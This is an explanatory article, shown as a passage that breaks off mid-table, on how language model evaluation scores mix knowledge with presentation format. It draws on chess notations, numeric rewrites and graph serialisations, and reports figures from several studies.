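# Separating Knowledge from Presentation Format in Language Model Evaluation

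## What an evaluation score mixes together

A language model evaluation is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Each task has a presentation format, which is the wording, layout and notation of its information, options and required answer, as opposed to their content. A low score can mean that the model lacks the knowledge being tested, but it can also mean that the model could not read the input, could not tell which answers were allowed, or answered correctly in a form that the scoring rule rejected. To separate these causes, evaluators present the same information in different formats and compare the scores.

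### One position, four prompts

Chess is a good example because its rules are exact and players have several standard ways to write down a position. Take the position after 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3, one of the most common in the game. Each side has advanced the pawn in front of its king by two squares, White has brought out a knight, and Black is to move. Suppose an evaluator asks a model for a good move in UCI (Universal Chess Interface) notation, which gives the starting square and then the destination. The usual reply is b8c6, which moves Black's knight from b8 to c6 to defend the e5 pawn against White's knight.

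The evaluator might give the position in Forsyth-Edwards Notation (FEN), a one-line code:

```
rnbqkbnr/pppp1ppp/8/4p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R b KQkq - 1 2
```

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) lists FEN's six fields in order. The first gives the pieces row by row from the eighth rank down to the first, with capital letters for White, lowercase letters for Black and digits for runs of empty squares. The others give the side to move (here b, for Black), the castling rights (here both players still have both), the square on which an en passant capture is possible (here none), the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move, and the number of the current move. FEN is a serialised representation, meaning that it packs a state into a compact string that the reader has to decode.

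An expanded representation lays the same pieces out square by square:

```
r n b q k b n r
p p p p . p p p
. . . . . . . .
. . . . p . . .
. . . . P . . .
. . . . . N . .
P P P P . P P P
R N B Q K B . R
```

A model given only the FEN line needs more than knowledge of chess. The line doesn't contain "f3", so to place White's knight there, the model has to recognize "5N2" as the third rank, because it is the sixth group from the top, and count five empty squares before the N. To find that Black's queen can go to h4, it has to establish that e7, f6, g5 and h4 are all empty, and those squares are in four different groups. The grid removes the arithmetic with digits. A language model still receives it as a string of characters, but each square now has its own symbol, and the squares of a diagonal fall at even intervals in the text. The grid as drawn omits whose turn it is, the castling rights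 and the rest of the last five FEN fields, so an evaluator who wants a fair comparison has to write them underneath.

Either version leaves the model with derived actions, which is to say that it must work out from the position and the rules which moves are permitted. The evaluator can instead supply enumerated actions by adding the list:

```
a7a6 a7a5 b7b6 b7b5 c7c6 c7c5 d7d6 d7d5 f7f6 f7f5
g7g6 g7g5 h7h6 h7h5 b8a6 b8c6 g8e7 g8f6 g8h6 f8e7
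f8d6 f8c5 f8b4 f8a3 d8e7 d8f6 d8g5 d8h4 e8e7
```

There are 29 legal moves: fourteen by pawns, five by the knights, five by a bishop, four by the queen and one by the king. A model given this list only has to choose from it, which makes a lucky guess much more likely. A program that typed two different squares at random would produce a legal move about once in 139 tries (29 out of 4,032 ordered pairs). A program that picked at random from the list would always produce a legal move and would choose b8c6 once in 29 tries on average.

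The list also provides hints. When it accompanies the bare grid, it reveals that Black is to move. When it accompanies the FEN line, a model that has decoded nothing can pick b8c6 because that string is so common in chess writing. A model could even produce b8c6 for any of the four prompts from familiarity with the opening alone, so this position is useful for explaining a test but would be a poor choice for a real one. Hu and colleagues built three of their test sets by playing random legal moves from the starting position, so that their models would be unlikely to have seen the resulting positions before.

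### The steps behind a correct answer

Whichever prompt the evaluator uses, a model earns its point only if all of the following go right:

1. The model reads the input correctly.
2. It holds the knowledge that the task needs and retrieves it.
3. It derives the options, unless the prompt lists them.
4. It chooses a good one.
5. It writes the answer in an acceptable form.
6. The answer arrives, and the grader marks it correctly.

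This list gives conditions, not a description of what happens inside the model or in what order. For example, a model that remembers the opening may never derive the other 28 moves. But failing any condition normally produces the same score of zero. If a model meets each of the six conditions 95% of the time, independently of the others, its score is 0.95 to the sixth power, or about 74%. A model that always meets five of the conditions but has the necessary knowledge for only 74% of the items gets the same score.

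A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short runs of characters. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the logarithm of that probability is the token's log-probability. An evaluator can score a candidate answer by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, without having the model write anything. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses "thinking" to mean any technique that has a model produce intermediate steps before its final answer, whether through an instruction to reason step by step or through special training.

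Models misread their input more often than one might expect. Late in 2025 Hu and colleagues asked six models for numerical evaluations of 500 chess positions without pawns, and then of the same positions rotated 180 degrees. In 818 of the 3,000 requests about rotated boards, the model declined to give an evaluation, saying that one side had more than one king, though every board had exactly one king on each side. The researchers made the positions by deleting the pawns from randomly played games, so their strangeness may have contributed. Still, a model that reports a nonexistent piece has misread the string, and an evaluator who recorded only the missing number could not have distinguished this from weak chess.

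Tokenisation can cause part of the trouble. In *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, Junkin and Nathanson (2025) trained language models to play chess from FEN. Training did not converge with the models' standard tokenisers (the programs that cut text into tokens), which merged neighbouring characters, so that a pawn next to a king ("pk") became one token. Training worked once the researchers split the text into single characters and wrote out the runs of empty squares. They made both changes together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

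The same experiment shows how an evaluator can measure the later steps separately. On about 12,800 positions, one of the trained models wrote a syntactically valid move 99.94% of the time, a legal move 99.91% of the time and the chess engine's preferred move about 58% of the time. Almost all of its errors were therefore in choosing among legal moves. However, the legality figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Junkin and Nathanson included the legal moves in their prompts.

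A model's score can depend mostly on whether it follows the required format. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had models play whole games against an opponent that moved at random. On each turn a model could request the board, request the legal moves or make a move. It lost the game if it used up ten exchanges without moving or failed three times in a row to give a valid action. Across 29 models without special training in reasoning, 71.9% of games ended that way, and only 2.8% ended with the opponent checkmating the model. DeepSeek-R1, which has such training, lost 60% of its games, none of them by checkmate. Kolasani and colleagues class these losses as failures to follow instructions. Some may be failures at chess, since the category includes repeated illegal moves, but the win rate is still not a good measure of how well these models understand the game.

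Finally, a score can reflect failures in the harness, the software around a model that supplies inputs, keeps history, offers tools and collects answers. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash returned no text in 144 calls because it reached the limit on output tokens, and 452 inputs to Kimi K2 Turbo failed because of its provider's rate limits. In a test of how often models rejected illegal chess positions, Kimi K2 Turbo scored 74.0% on all 500 positions but 80.6% on the 459 it answered, a difference due to missing answers rather than knowledge of chess.

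### Encoded and accessible knowledge

A model can hold knowledge that it fails to retrieve, although the list above puts holding and retrieving on the same line. Encoded knowledge is information stored in a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, whether or not a given question brings it out. Accessible knowledge is encoded information that the model can use in a given question format. Calderon and colleagues give the example of the band Oasis, which played its first concert at the Boardwalk club. A model may answer correctly when asked where Oasis first played, but fail when asked which famous band first played at the Boardwalk.

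Their definitions rest entirely on behaviour, so they work for models whose parameters outsiders cannot inspect. For each question $q$ the researchers collected eight answers and computed a grade from the number correct, $c_q$, and the number incorrect, $i_q$:

$$g(q)=\frac{c_q}{c_q+i_q}$$

A model counts as encoding a fact if its grade exceeds 0.5 on at least one of two tasks that recreate the context in which it probably encountered the fact. One task gives it the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer, and the other replaces the passage's last sentence with a direct question. A model counts as knowing the fact only if its grade exceeds 0.5 on each of four ordinary questions, two in each direction (from the band to the club, and from the club to the band).

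Encoding requires at least one success because a single success in a favourable setting is evidence that the information is there, while knowledge requires success on all four questions because robust knowledge should survive rewording. A model that answers three of the four correctly therefore has accessible knowledge in three formats but, on this strict definition, does not know the fact. The researchers switched thinking off when they tested encoding because a model that can think might infer the fact from other things it had stored.

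Of the 2,150 facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98%. Without thinking, the same models failed to recall 25 to 33%. An ordinary accuracy score would group nearly all of those failures with facts the models had never learned. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that the encoding test can also miss stored facts, since a model may store a fact that it reproduces in neither setting.

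These definitions fit facts better than they fit chess. How a knight moves is a fact that a model can store, but the model would normally have to compute the 29 legal moves in the example position. Even with perfect access to every rule, it could apply one incorrectly.

### Competence and performance

Linguists faced a version of this problem before language models existed. Chomsky (1965), in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that language in actual situations. Performance depends on competence and on other factors, including memory, attention and error. One of his examples is the sentence "I called the man who wrote the book that you told me about up", which is grammatical but which people find clumsy and avoid. Moving "up" next to "called" removes the difficulty. Both versions have the same content,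 and a listener who stumbles over the clumsy one is not missing any rule of English.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines, mainly image classifiers. He argues that comparisons should be "species-fair", meaning that researchers should allow for the constraints that keep a system from showing what it knows, as psychologists already do with infants and animals. For example, infants stare longer, as if surprised, at an object that floats without support, even though they drop their own toys as if they didn't know that objects fall. The staring test can detect this knowledge because it requires no skill with the hands.

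A subject may still fail after a test is adapted to its limitations. Chimpanzees cannot form the sounds of English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Because signing does not require speech, this failure was much better evidence of a real difference in linguistic ability than a failure to speak English would have been.

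Listing the legal moves in a chess position makes the same sort of allowance for a model. Whether a constraint is superficial, however, depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. The list is useful for testing how well a model judges chess moves, because the model no longer has to work out which moves are legal. But working that out is part of playing chess, so in a test of whether the model can play, the list gives away some of the answer.

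### Same information, different work

Saying that the FEN line and the grid present "the same" position could mean either of two things, which Larkin and Simon (1987) distinguish in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*. Two representations are informationally equivalent if a reader can infer everything in either one from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, whatever a reader can infer quickly and easily from one can be inferred just as quickly and easily from the other. Larkin and Simon credit the distinction to Simon's earlier work, and Waszek (2022), in *Informational equivalence but computational differences?*, traces it to a 1970s debate about whether the mind contains image-like representations.

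The FEN line and the bare grid are not informationally equivalent, because nobody can recover the castling rights from the grid. Adding the missing fields to the grid would make them equivalent. Adding a list of legal moves to the FEN line gives no new information to a reader who knows the rules, though it saves the work of inferring the moves. But whether the model knows the rules may be part of what the evaluator is trying to find out.

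Computational equivalence depends on the reader even more. Larkin and Simon point out that "easily" has no meaning until we specify which operations the reader can perform and how fast. Someone who reads Russian in Cyrillic and English in Roman letters will struggle with Russian in Roman letters, although little has changed except the alphabet. Everyone can see which squares on a chessboard are empty, but a strong player also sees an open file, which is a clear column running towards the opponent's side.

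Models differ in the same way. Hu and colleagues gave each of their six models 500 positions both as FEN and as an English description containing everything in the FEN. GPT-5.1's two evaluations of a position were within 300 centipawns of each other, roughly the value of a knight or bishop, in 97.4% of cases, compared with 54.2% for Grok 4.1 Fast. In some of the remaining cases, a model left a version unanswered or gave a score reserved for forced checkmate. With only one call per version, it is also impossible to tell how much of the disagreement is random variation between calls. Even so, the two formats probably weren't equally easy for both models.

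### What the separation is for

The most practical use of separating knowledge from format is diagnosis, because different failures need different fixes. Calderon and colleagues note that a model that never stored a fact needs more training data or more capacity, while one that stored it but cannot recall it may need only a change in the later stages of training. In Junkin and Nathanson's case, the fix was to change how the text was split up, and more chess games would presumably not have helped.

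Comparisons between models also require separating knowledge from format. Kolasani and colleagues ran o4-mini and Grok 3 Mini, both at low reasoning effort, through several versions of their chess test, in which winning every game scores 100 and equal wins and losses score 50. With a drawn board and legal moves available on request, o4-mini led by 73.3 to 61.7. It led by 95.0 to 63.3 when FEN replaced the drawn board, and by 86.7 to 36.7 when the legal moves were then removed. Its lead was therefore about 12, 32 or 50 points, depending on the format. Each score comes from only thirty games and could easily be off by several points, but even allowing for that, it would be rash to treat any one of these gaps as the difference between the two models at chess.

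Testing a model in more than one format also helps an evaluator avoid mistaking a poor test for a missing ability. Suppose a model fails when given a chess position only as a FEN line, then succeeds when given a complete grid and a list of legal moves. The first failure does not show that the model can't tell a good move from a bad one, though it may still be unable to find the legal moves by itself. If it fails in both formats, difficulty decoding the string or deriving the moves can't explain the second failure, so the evaluator has better reason to suspect that the knowledge is missing.

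## Writing two versions that carry the same information

Before comparing scores, an evaluator has to establish that both versions carry the same information. For example, a FEN line records which side may still castle, which a drawn board doesn't show. If a model scores higher with the FEN line, that extra information could be the reason, rather than the notation.

### The procedure

1. State the knowledge claim that the scores are meant to support, for example "given a chess position, this model usually finds one of the best moves".
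2. Store each item once, in a canonical form, which is a fixed record of everything that any version will need.
3. Write a program that generates every version from the canonical form.
4. Convert each version back to the canonical form and compare the result with the original.
5. List what each version adds, drops or makes easier.

Evaluators first decide what claim they want to test, because the claim determines what information the versions must share. A test of whether a model finds good chess moves must include the castling rights in both versions, since they affect which moves are good, but a test of whether it can count the pieces can leave them out.

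A program that generates a version from the canonical form alone cannot add facts about the item, and the conversion back shows whether it has lost any. Let $x$ be the canonical record of an item, $f_A$ the program that writes version A, and $r_A$ the program that reads version A and rebuilds the record. Version A is complete if

$$r_A(f_A(x)) = x$$

for every item in the test. If version B passes the same test, then $f_B(r_A(a))$ turns any text $a$ in version A into the matching text in version B, and the reverse works too. The two versions are then informationally equivalent in Larkin and Simon's sense.

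The test can still miss an error if one person writes both programs. If they number the ranks the wrong way round in each, the upside-down board will convert back perfectly. It is safer to use a reading program that someone else wrote, run it on the exact text that the model will receive, and check a few items by eye. The test should also compare contents rather than strings of characters. After 1. e4, for example, some chess programs record e3 as the en passant square, while others write a dash because no black pawn can capture there, but the legal moves are the same.

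Freely reworded versions aren't guaranteed to carry the same information, so it helps to generate even ordinary prose from a template. Hu and colleagues compared FEN with English descriptions generated from a template that had a place for each part of the FEN, so a program could rebuild the FEN from the English.

Ready-made software can drop information too. Hu and colleagues also tested whether models gave the same evaluation to a position and its left-right mirror image, which they produced with the python-chess library. Mirroring moves the kings' home squares to the d-file, where castling is illegal, so the library removed the castling rights in 349 of the 500 pairs. Mirroring those positions again would not restore the rights, so a conversion-back test would have flagged them. The researchers instead kept a pair only if Stockfish, a strong chess engine, gave the two positions nearly equal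 evaluations. That check is reasonable for testing evaluation but too weak for testing legal moves, because castling may be possible in only one of the two positions. Swapping the colours avoids the problem, since each side's castling rights pass to the other side and a second swap restores the original.

### Auditing a chess position

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) happens to use the same position as the example in the previous section, and gives it in three notations: as FEN, as a list of UCI moves (e2e4 e7e5 g1f3) and in Portable Game Notation, or PGN (1. e4 e5 2. Nf3). PGN records a whole game as its moves, often after a header that names the event and the players. An audit of FEN, a bare drawn board and a PGN record looks like this:

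| Information | FEN | Drawn board | PGN record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the pieces stand | Yes, after decoding | Yes | Only by replaying the moves |
| Side to move | Yes | No | By counting the moves |
| Castling rights | Yes | No | By replaying the moves |
| En passant square | Yes | No | From the last move |
| Move counters | Yes | No | By replaying the moves |
| Earlier positions | No | No | By replaying the moves |
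| Players' ratings, result | No | No | Often |

Evaluators can easily lose information when they convert a chess position from one format to another. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026), for instance, gives an example that converts only the piece-placement field to a grid, so the grid doesn't show whose turn it is. The same problem may affect the gain of about 22 points that o4-mini made when Kolasani and colleagues replaced their drawn board with FEN. Unless the software wrote the castling rights beside the drawing, the two versions differed in information as well as notation.

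Requesting the legal moves would not have restored the castling rights. In the example position, Black still has the right to castle later, but castling is not among the legal moves because other pieces stand between the king and the rooks. The omission probably explains little of the gain against an opponent that moves at random, but one line of text stating the castling rights would have removed the doubt.

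The evaluator can avoid writing the castling rights beneath the board by choosing positions in which both kings have left their starting squares, since the board then shows that neither side may castle. This shortens the prompt, but the results don't measure performance in openings.

PGN is harder to match with FEN, because many games lead to the same position. The games 1. d4 Nf6 2. c4 e6 and 1. c4 Nf6 2. d4 e6 end in the same FEN line, which doesn't show which one was played. Junkin and Nathanson point out that this lost history matters for the rule that a game can end in a draw when the same position occurs three times. A player with only the current FEN can't know that a move would repeat a position. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) had language models play chess against one another from FEN, and added the last ten moves to the prompt because so many games were ending in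 draws by repetition.

If any version will include the game's history, the canonical form has to be the game record, because a program can compute the FEN from the moves but can't recover the moves from the FEN. The evaluator should also remove the header and the result, since a record that ends in "1-0" shows that White went on to win, which is a large hint in a test of who stands better.

Even with a clean record of the moves, a model has to work out the board, which FEN gives directly. Liu and colleagues tested models on the same 1,000 positions, presented both as FEN and as the moves of the game, without listing the legal moves. OpenAI's o3 chose one of Stockfish's three best moves 62.0% of the time when given FEN and 43.5% when given only the moves. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 23.7% to 10.9%. The moves arrived one at a time in a conversation that averaged 47 turns, so the length of the conversation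 may have contributed to the lower scores. A cleaner design would give the moves in both versions and add the FEN line to only one. Both versions would then carry the same information, and the difference in scores would come mainly from having to work out the board.

### Rewriting numbers exactly

Arithmetic allows a stricter test than chess because a program can guarantee that two ways of writing a number are equal. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) tested whether models solve a word problem equally well when it gives a volume as 3/4 L and as 0.75 L. The study stored each of 3,600 problems as a small program whose quantities were exact fractions, so the correct answer was also exact. It then generated 8,600 prompts, with one standard version of each problem and 1,000 rewritten prompts of each of five kinds.

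The rewrites turned decimals into fractions or percentages, whole numbers into scientific notation (8230 into 8.23 × 10³), digits into words, and quantities into smaller units (2 m into 200 cm). Restrictions ruled out rounding. For example, the rewrites turned only terminating decimals into fractions and only whole numbers with three significant digits into scientific notation. When the units changed, the question still asked for the answer in the larger unit.

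Atta-Duncan ran five systems whose parameters are public, including one model, Qwen3.5-9B, stored at two levels of numerical precision. Each system answered each prompt once, choosing the most probable token at every step. The study reports how often a system solved the standard version and how often it solved every version of a problem:

| System | Standard version correct | All versions correct | Largest drop from one kind of rewrite |
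|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.3% | 96.3% | 7.2 points (fractions) |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 4-bit | 99.5% | 94.2% | 9.6 points (scientific notation) |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 8-bit | 99.5% | 93.5% | 11.3 points (scientific notation) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.6% | 98.1% | 2.6 points (units) |
| Mistral Small 4 | 96.9% | 84.8% | 28.1 points (units) |

A score that requires every version to be correct would fall somewhat even if errors were random, because each problem gives the model about 2.4 chances to fail. If Mistral's errors were independent and as frequent as on the standard prompts, it would have solved every version of roughly 93% of the problems, but it did so for only 84.8%. No system gave the same wrong answer to every version of a problem more than 0.3% of the time.

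In one problem, a carpenter cuts 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long, and the question asks for their total length in metres. Mistral correctly multiplied 11 by 330 to get 3,630 centimetres, then answered "3630 meters". Of its 301 errors on the unit prompts, 265 were off by an exact power of ten, nearly all of them in two of the study's six problem templates. The two versions of the carpenter's problem carry the same information, but the one in centimetres requires an extra conversion at the end. The last step of the procedure, listing what each version makes easier or harder, is meant to catch this kind of difference.

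Averages can also hide changes on individual problems. Mistral solved 91.6% of one set of 1,000 problems with decimals and 91.4% with percentages, but 44 problems were correct only with decimals and 42 only with percentages. One answer per prompt is not enough to tell how many of those 86 changes came from the format and how many would have occurred if the same prompt were run twice.

The scores in the table are corrected. The original scoring program accepted answers such as 1.494e4 but rejected 1.494 × 10^4, although the instructions mentioned no such restriction. Under that program, accuracy on the scientific-notation prompts ranged from 0.5% to 34.7%. After a fixed set of rewrites put the rejected answers into a form the program accepted, accuracy ranged from 88.6% to 99.6%. The study's expected answers had passed a conversion-back test, but such a test covers only text that the evaluator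 writes, so it can't reveal a mismatch with what models write.

To see whether any rewording would cause as much disagreement, Atta-Duncan took 120 of the problems and compared two sets of three prompts. One set changed the wording but kept all the numbers and units, while the other kept the wording but changed how the numbers were written. The three answers did not all agree in 15 of 1,200 cases when the wording changed and in 122 of 1,200 when the numbers did. In all but one of the 122 cases, the final answer, usually the one that two of the three prompts agreed on, was still correct, so disagreement was a poor sign of a wrong answer.

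These results come from artificial problems, and some rewrites appeared in only one template. For example, scientific notation appeared only in problems that added large volumes, so the study can't show how it would affect other kinds of problems.

### Differences that survive an exact conversion

Two versions can be converted into each other without losing information and still differ in length, in how the tokeniser divides them and in how familiar they are to the model.

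Length is the easiest difference to measure. In the example position, the piece-placement field of the FEN takes 49 characters and the grid takes 127, counting spaces and line breaks. An evaluator can count the tokens in each version and pad the shorter one with irrelevant text, or write the FEN line twice. Padding equalises the total lengths but not the distances between related symbols. On the grid, each square is 16 characters from the square below it, whereas in FEN the distance varies. Irrelevant text can also reduce the model's accuracy, and repetition can improve it.

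Input format can also affect output length. Atta-Duncan's systems generally wrote longer answers to prompts with fractions, and the Qwen models did the same with scientific notation. Qwen3.5-9B at 8-bit precision reached its 1,024-token limit on 110 of the 1,000 scientific-notation prompts. Of the answers it finished, 99.6% were correct, so the token limit may explain most of the 11-point drop in the table, though the unfinished problems could also have been the harder ones. Raising the limit and counting unfinished answers separately would help distinguish these explanations. But a model that writes more also has more opportunity to reason, and changing the limit would not remove that difference.

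Junkin and Nathanson's failed training runs showed why the division into tokens matters. Even a format that looks regular can be tokenised inconsistently. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) describes a grid in which recent Qwen and Llama tokenisers merged a dot at the end of a row with the line break into one token, but kept a pawn and a line break as two. A space before each line break prevents this. The researchers noticed too late to change their own training, but the effect may have been small, since a Qwen2.5 model had scored about the same with plain FEN, FEN with spaces and the grid at the outset.

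To investigate the effect of tokenisation, an evaluator can go from FEN to the grid in stages: replace the digits with dots, then put spaces between the symbols, then replace the slashes with line breaks. If the score jumps at one stage, the evaluator knows which change to investigate. This is more informative than running every version through the model's tokeniser and adjusting the spacing until each square gets the same number of tokens, because extra spaces lengthen the text and make it less like anything in the training data. The staged conversion still can't prove that tokenisation is the cause, because each stage also changes the length or the look of the text. Atta-Duncan makes the same reservation about the number study, which did not change the tokenisers.

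Familiarity is the hardest of these differences to control. The chess benchmark *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) uses only FEN, PGN and UCI because models have almost certainly seen all three in training. That makes sense for a benchmark with a single format, but when two formats are compared, this familiarity gives FEN an advantage over a grid that the evaluator has just invented. The evaluator could replace the piece letters in both versions with arbitrary symbols and supply the same key, but FEN's slashes and digits would still be familiar, and using the key would add a new task. The evaluator could also include a few worked examples of the rarer format, though these can hardly make up for the amount of FEN in the training data.

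With an open model, the evaluator can also measure the average log-probability the model gives each version's tokens. A low value may mean the format is unfamiliar. A high value is harder to interpret, because long rows of dots are easy to predict even for a model that has seen few such boards.

### Checking that the model has read the input

An evaluator can also ask the model to restate the input. If a model given a chess position can't list where the pieces are, its choice of move reveals little about its knowledge of chess.

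Wen and colleagues include such a question in their benchmark. The model is given a FEN line and must list every piece with its square, in a fixed order. The equivalent check for a game record is to apply a series of moves and write out the resulting position, and the benchmark includes questions of this kind with up to 15 moves. They also tried supplying the list of pieces along with the FEN in their other questions. Overall accuracy rose from 14.5% to 23.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 24.1% to 31.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only 100 of the benchmark's 3,500 items ask for the list, so supplying the answer to those could account for at most three points of either gain. Most of the improvement must have come from other questions that the models had been getting wrong with the FEN alone.

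This result also shows why the check belongs in a separate request. If a model restates the board before choosing a move, it can work from that expanded representation, and the evaluator is no longer testing how well it plays from FEN.

In a separate check, Liu and colleagues gave models a FEN line and the name of one square, and asked which piece stood there and where it could legally move. Some of the 200 items named an empty square or a piece belonging to the side whose turn it wasn't. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 named the piece correctly every time, and GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 98% of the time.

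Most of these models still played poorly. Without a list of legal moves, GPT-4.1 chose one of Stockfish's three best moves in 29.3% of positions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 18.2%, compared with 14.8% for a program that picked legal moves at random. On chess puzzles that require every move of the solution, both models scored 7.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 14.0%, while Maia-1100, an engine built to play like a human amateur, scored 74.6%. An inability to decode FEN can't explain most of that gap. Qwen3-8B, however, named the right piece only 36% of the time, so its failure to produce a legal move in nine positions out of ten could easily have started with misreading the board.

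Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because naming one piece is easier than keeping track of all of them. A model that was right about each square 98% of the time, independently, would get all 64 right on only 27% of boards. Real misreadings probably cluster in a few difficult positions, which would make the figure higher. A model that reads a board well when that is its whole task may also read it badly while planning a move. DeepSeek-R1 found 98.4% of the legal moves when Liu and colleagues asked about a particular piece, yet it failed to give a legal move in 17.5% of positions when it had to choose a move itself.

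## Changing how the input is written: boards, graphs, tables and grids

A graph is a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). Its nodes have no natural names and its edges have no natural order, whereas the squares of a chessboard have fixed names. An evaluator can therefore write a graph in many more ways than a chess position, and experiments with graphs show most clearly which changes to the input matter.

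### Graphs

Take a graph with four nodes and three edges, which join 1 to 2, 1 to 3, and 3 to 4. There are three common ways to write it:

```
Edge list:         (1, 2), (1, 3), (3, 4)

Adjacency list:    1: 2, 3
                   2: 1
                   3: 1, 4
                   4: 3

Adjacency matrix:  0 1 1 0
                   1 0 0 0
                   1 0 0 1
                   0 0 1 0
```

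In the matrix, the 1 in row 3, column 4 means that an edge joins nodes 3 and 4. All three versions carry the same information if the edge list comes with the number of nodes, but they suit different questions. To find the neighbours of node 3, a reader has to scan the whole edge list but only one line of the adjacency list. Counting the edges is easier with the edge list, because the adjacency list shows every edge twice, so the reader has to halve the total.

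*Talk like a Graph* (Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi, 2023) was an early study of the effects of writing a graph in different ways. It used Google's PaLM models and a small set of simple tasks. *Lost in Serialization* (Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues, 2026) covered far more tasks and separated three ways two written versions of a graph can differ. They can give the nodes different names. They can differ in structure, which includes the choice between lists and a matrix and the order of the entries. Or they can differ only in syntax, as when the same edge list appears as plain text, JSON (a common data format) or Python code.

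The researchers used 49 tasks from a benchmark called Erdős, with 100 graphs for each, and tested six models. Two were small Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Two were versions of G1, which Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) made by training those Qwen models further on problems from the same benchmark. The last two were OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, which reason before they answer. Here are the results of three of the models on two of the tasks, as percentages of correct answers:

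| Task | Format | Qwen 7B | G1 7B | gpt-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the edges | Edge list, benchmark's order | 60.0 | 97.0 | 91.0 |
| | Edge list, shuffled | 43.1 | 87.5 | 80.9 |
| | Adjacency list | 15.1 | 17.4 | 85.0 |
| | Adjacency matrix | 8.0 | 10.0 | 62.0 |
| List a node's neighbours | Edge list, sorted by first node | 72.2 | 98.5 | 65.4 |
| | Edge list, shuffled | 52.1 | 84.7 | 68.5 |
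| | Adjacency list | 86.3 | 96.5 | 68.0 |
| | Adjacency matrix | 32.0 | 39.0 | 78.0 |

For Qwen 7B, the adjacency list was the best of these formats for listing neighbours and one of the worst for counting edges. An evaluator who tested only one task would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which format the model reads better. The ranking also changes between models, since gpt-oss-20B listed neighbours most accurately from the matrix, which was the worst format for the other two models.

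That last result may be partly noise, because each matrix score comes from a single run on 100 graphs. Herbst and colleagues ran the Qwen and G1 models without randomness in token choice and compared the scores with published ones from runs that allowed a little randomness. Average accuracy differed by less than one point, but accuracy on a few tasks differed by up to 15 points, so a difference of that size on one task is only suggestive.

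To count edges from an adjacency list instead of an edge list, a model must read a new layout and halve the total. The researchers also tried edge lists that gave each edge in both directions, which adds the halving without changing the layout. With these edges sorted by first node, G1 7B's edge-counting accuracy fell from 96.4% to 16.7%, even though the prompt stated that each edge appeared twice. gpt-oss-20B's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 71.8%. In the benchmark's own format each edge appears once, so G1 could always succeed by counting the pairs. Its low score with doubled edges is poor evidence that it can't read the graph. If most of its wrong answers were exactly twice the right one, it read every edge but didn't halve the total.

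The order of the entries matters because it determines how far apart related facts are. A sorted edge list keeps many of a node's edges together, while shuffling scatters them, and Qwen 7B's accuracy at listing neighbours fell by 20 points when the edges were shuffled. An adjacency list keeps each node's neighbours on one line even when the lines and the entries within them are shuffled. Qwen 7B scored 86.3% on that shuffled version, the same as when the lines were in order. In *Can Graph Descriptive Order Affect Solving Graph Problems with LLMs?*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) had already found that models did worse with randomly ordered edges than with edges in the order a systematic search would reach them.

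Renaming the nodes is different, because any correct method of solving the problem still takes about as many steps. If 1 becomes 4, 3 becomes 1 and 4 becomes 3 in the graph above, the sorted edge list becomes (1, 3), (1, 4), (2, 4), but the graph keeps the same shape. Herbst and colleagues randomly renamed the nodes of every graph ten times, sorting the edges after each renaming so that their order would not change as well.

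G1's accuracy fell more than Qwen's, and one of the tasks suggests why. The model is given a bipartite graph, whose nodes form two groups with edges only between the groups, and must pair up as many nodes as possible across them. In the Erdős graphs, one group always had the low numbers and the other the high numbers. Training on such graphs could teach a model to split the nodes by number instead of by their edges, a shortcut that fails when the nodes are randomly renamed. Testing only with the original numbers would have overstated G1's skill at graphs.

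By another measure, however, G1 was more consistent than Qwen. On tasks with numerical answers, G1's answers varied less across the ten renamed versions of a graph, mostly because G1 was right more often. On the hardest tasks, its answers varied less without being much more accurate. A model can give the same answer to every version because it has understood the graph or because it repeats the same mistake, so evaluations should measure accuracy alongside consistency.

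### The same graph in a story

People who need the shortest route between two places usually describe the places rather than numbering nodes. *GRAIN* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that varies both the names and the story. A program inserts each graph into eight templates, so the story and plain versions contain the same graph. The templates combine plain or story wording with four naming schemes: consecutive numbers, random numbers such as 8392, meaningful names, and a mixture of meaningless strings and aliases. In one story, someone wants to walk with a sick sibling from Xundral View to a hospital at Zaphrel Summit, and lists the distances between landmarks.

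The researchers gave several models shortest-path problems in all eight versions. The scores below are percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Wording | Consecutive numbers | Random numbers | Meaningful names | Mixed, with aliases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | Plain | 83.3 | 66.7 | 75.0 | 70.0 |
| | Story | 71.7 | 76.7 | 68.3 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek 3.2, reasoning | Plain | 96.6 | 91.5 | 93.2 | 96.7 |
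| | Story | 86.4 | 94.9 | 91.5 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Plain | 23.3 | 13.3 | 51.7 | 40.0 |
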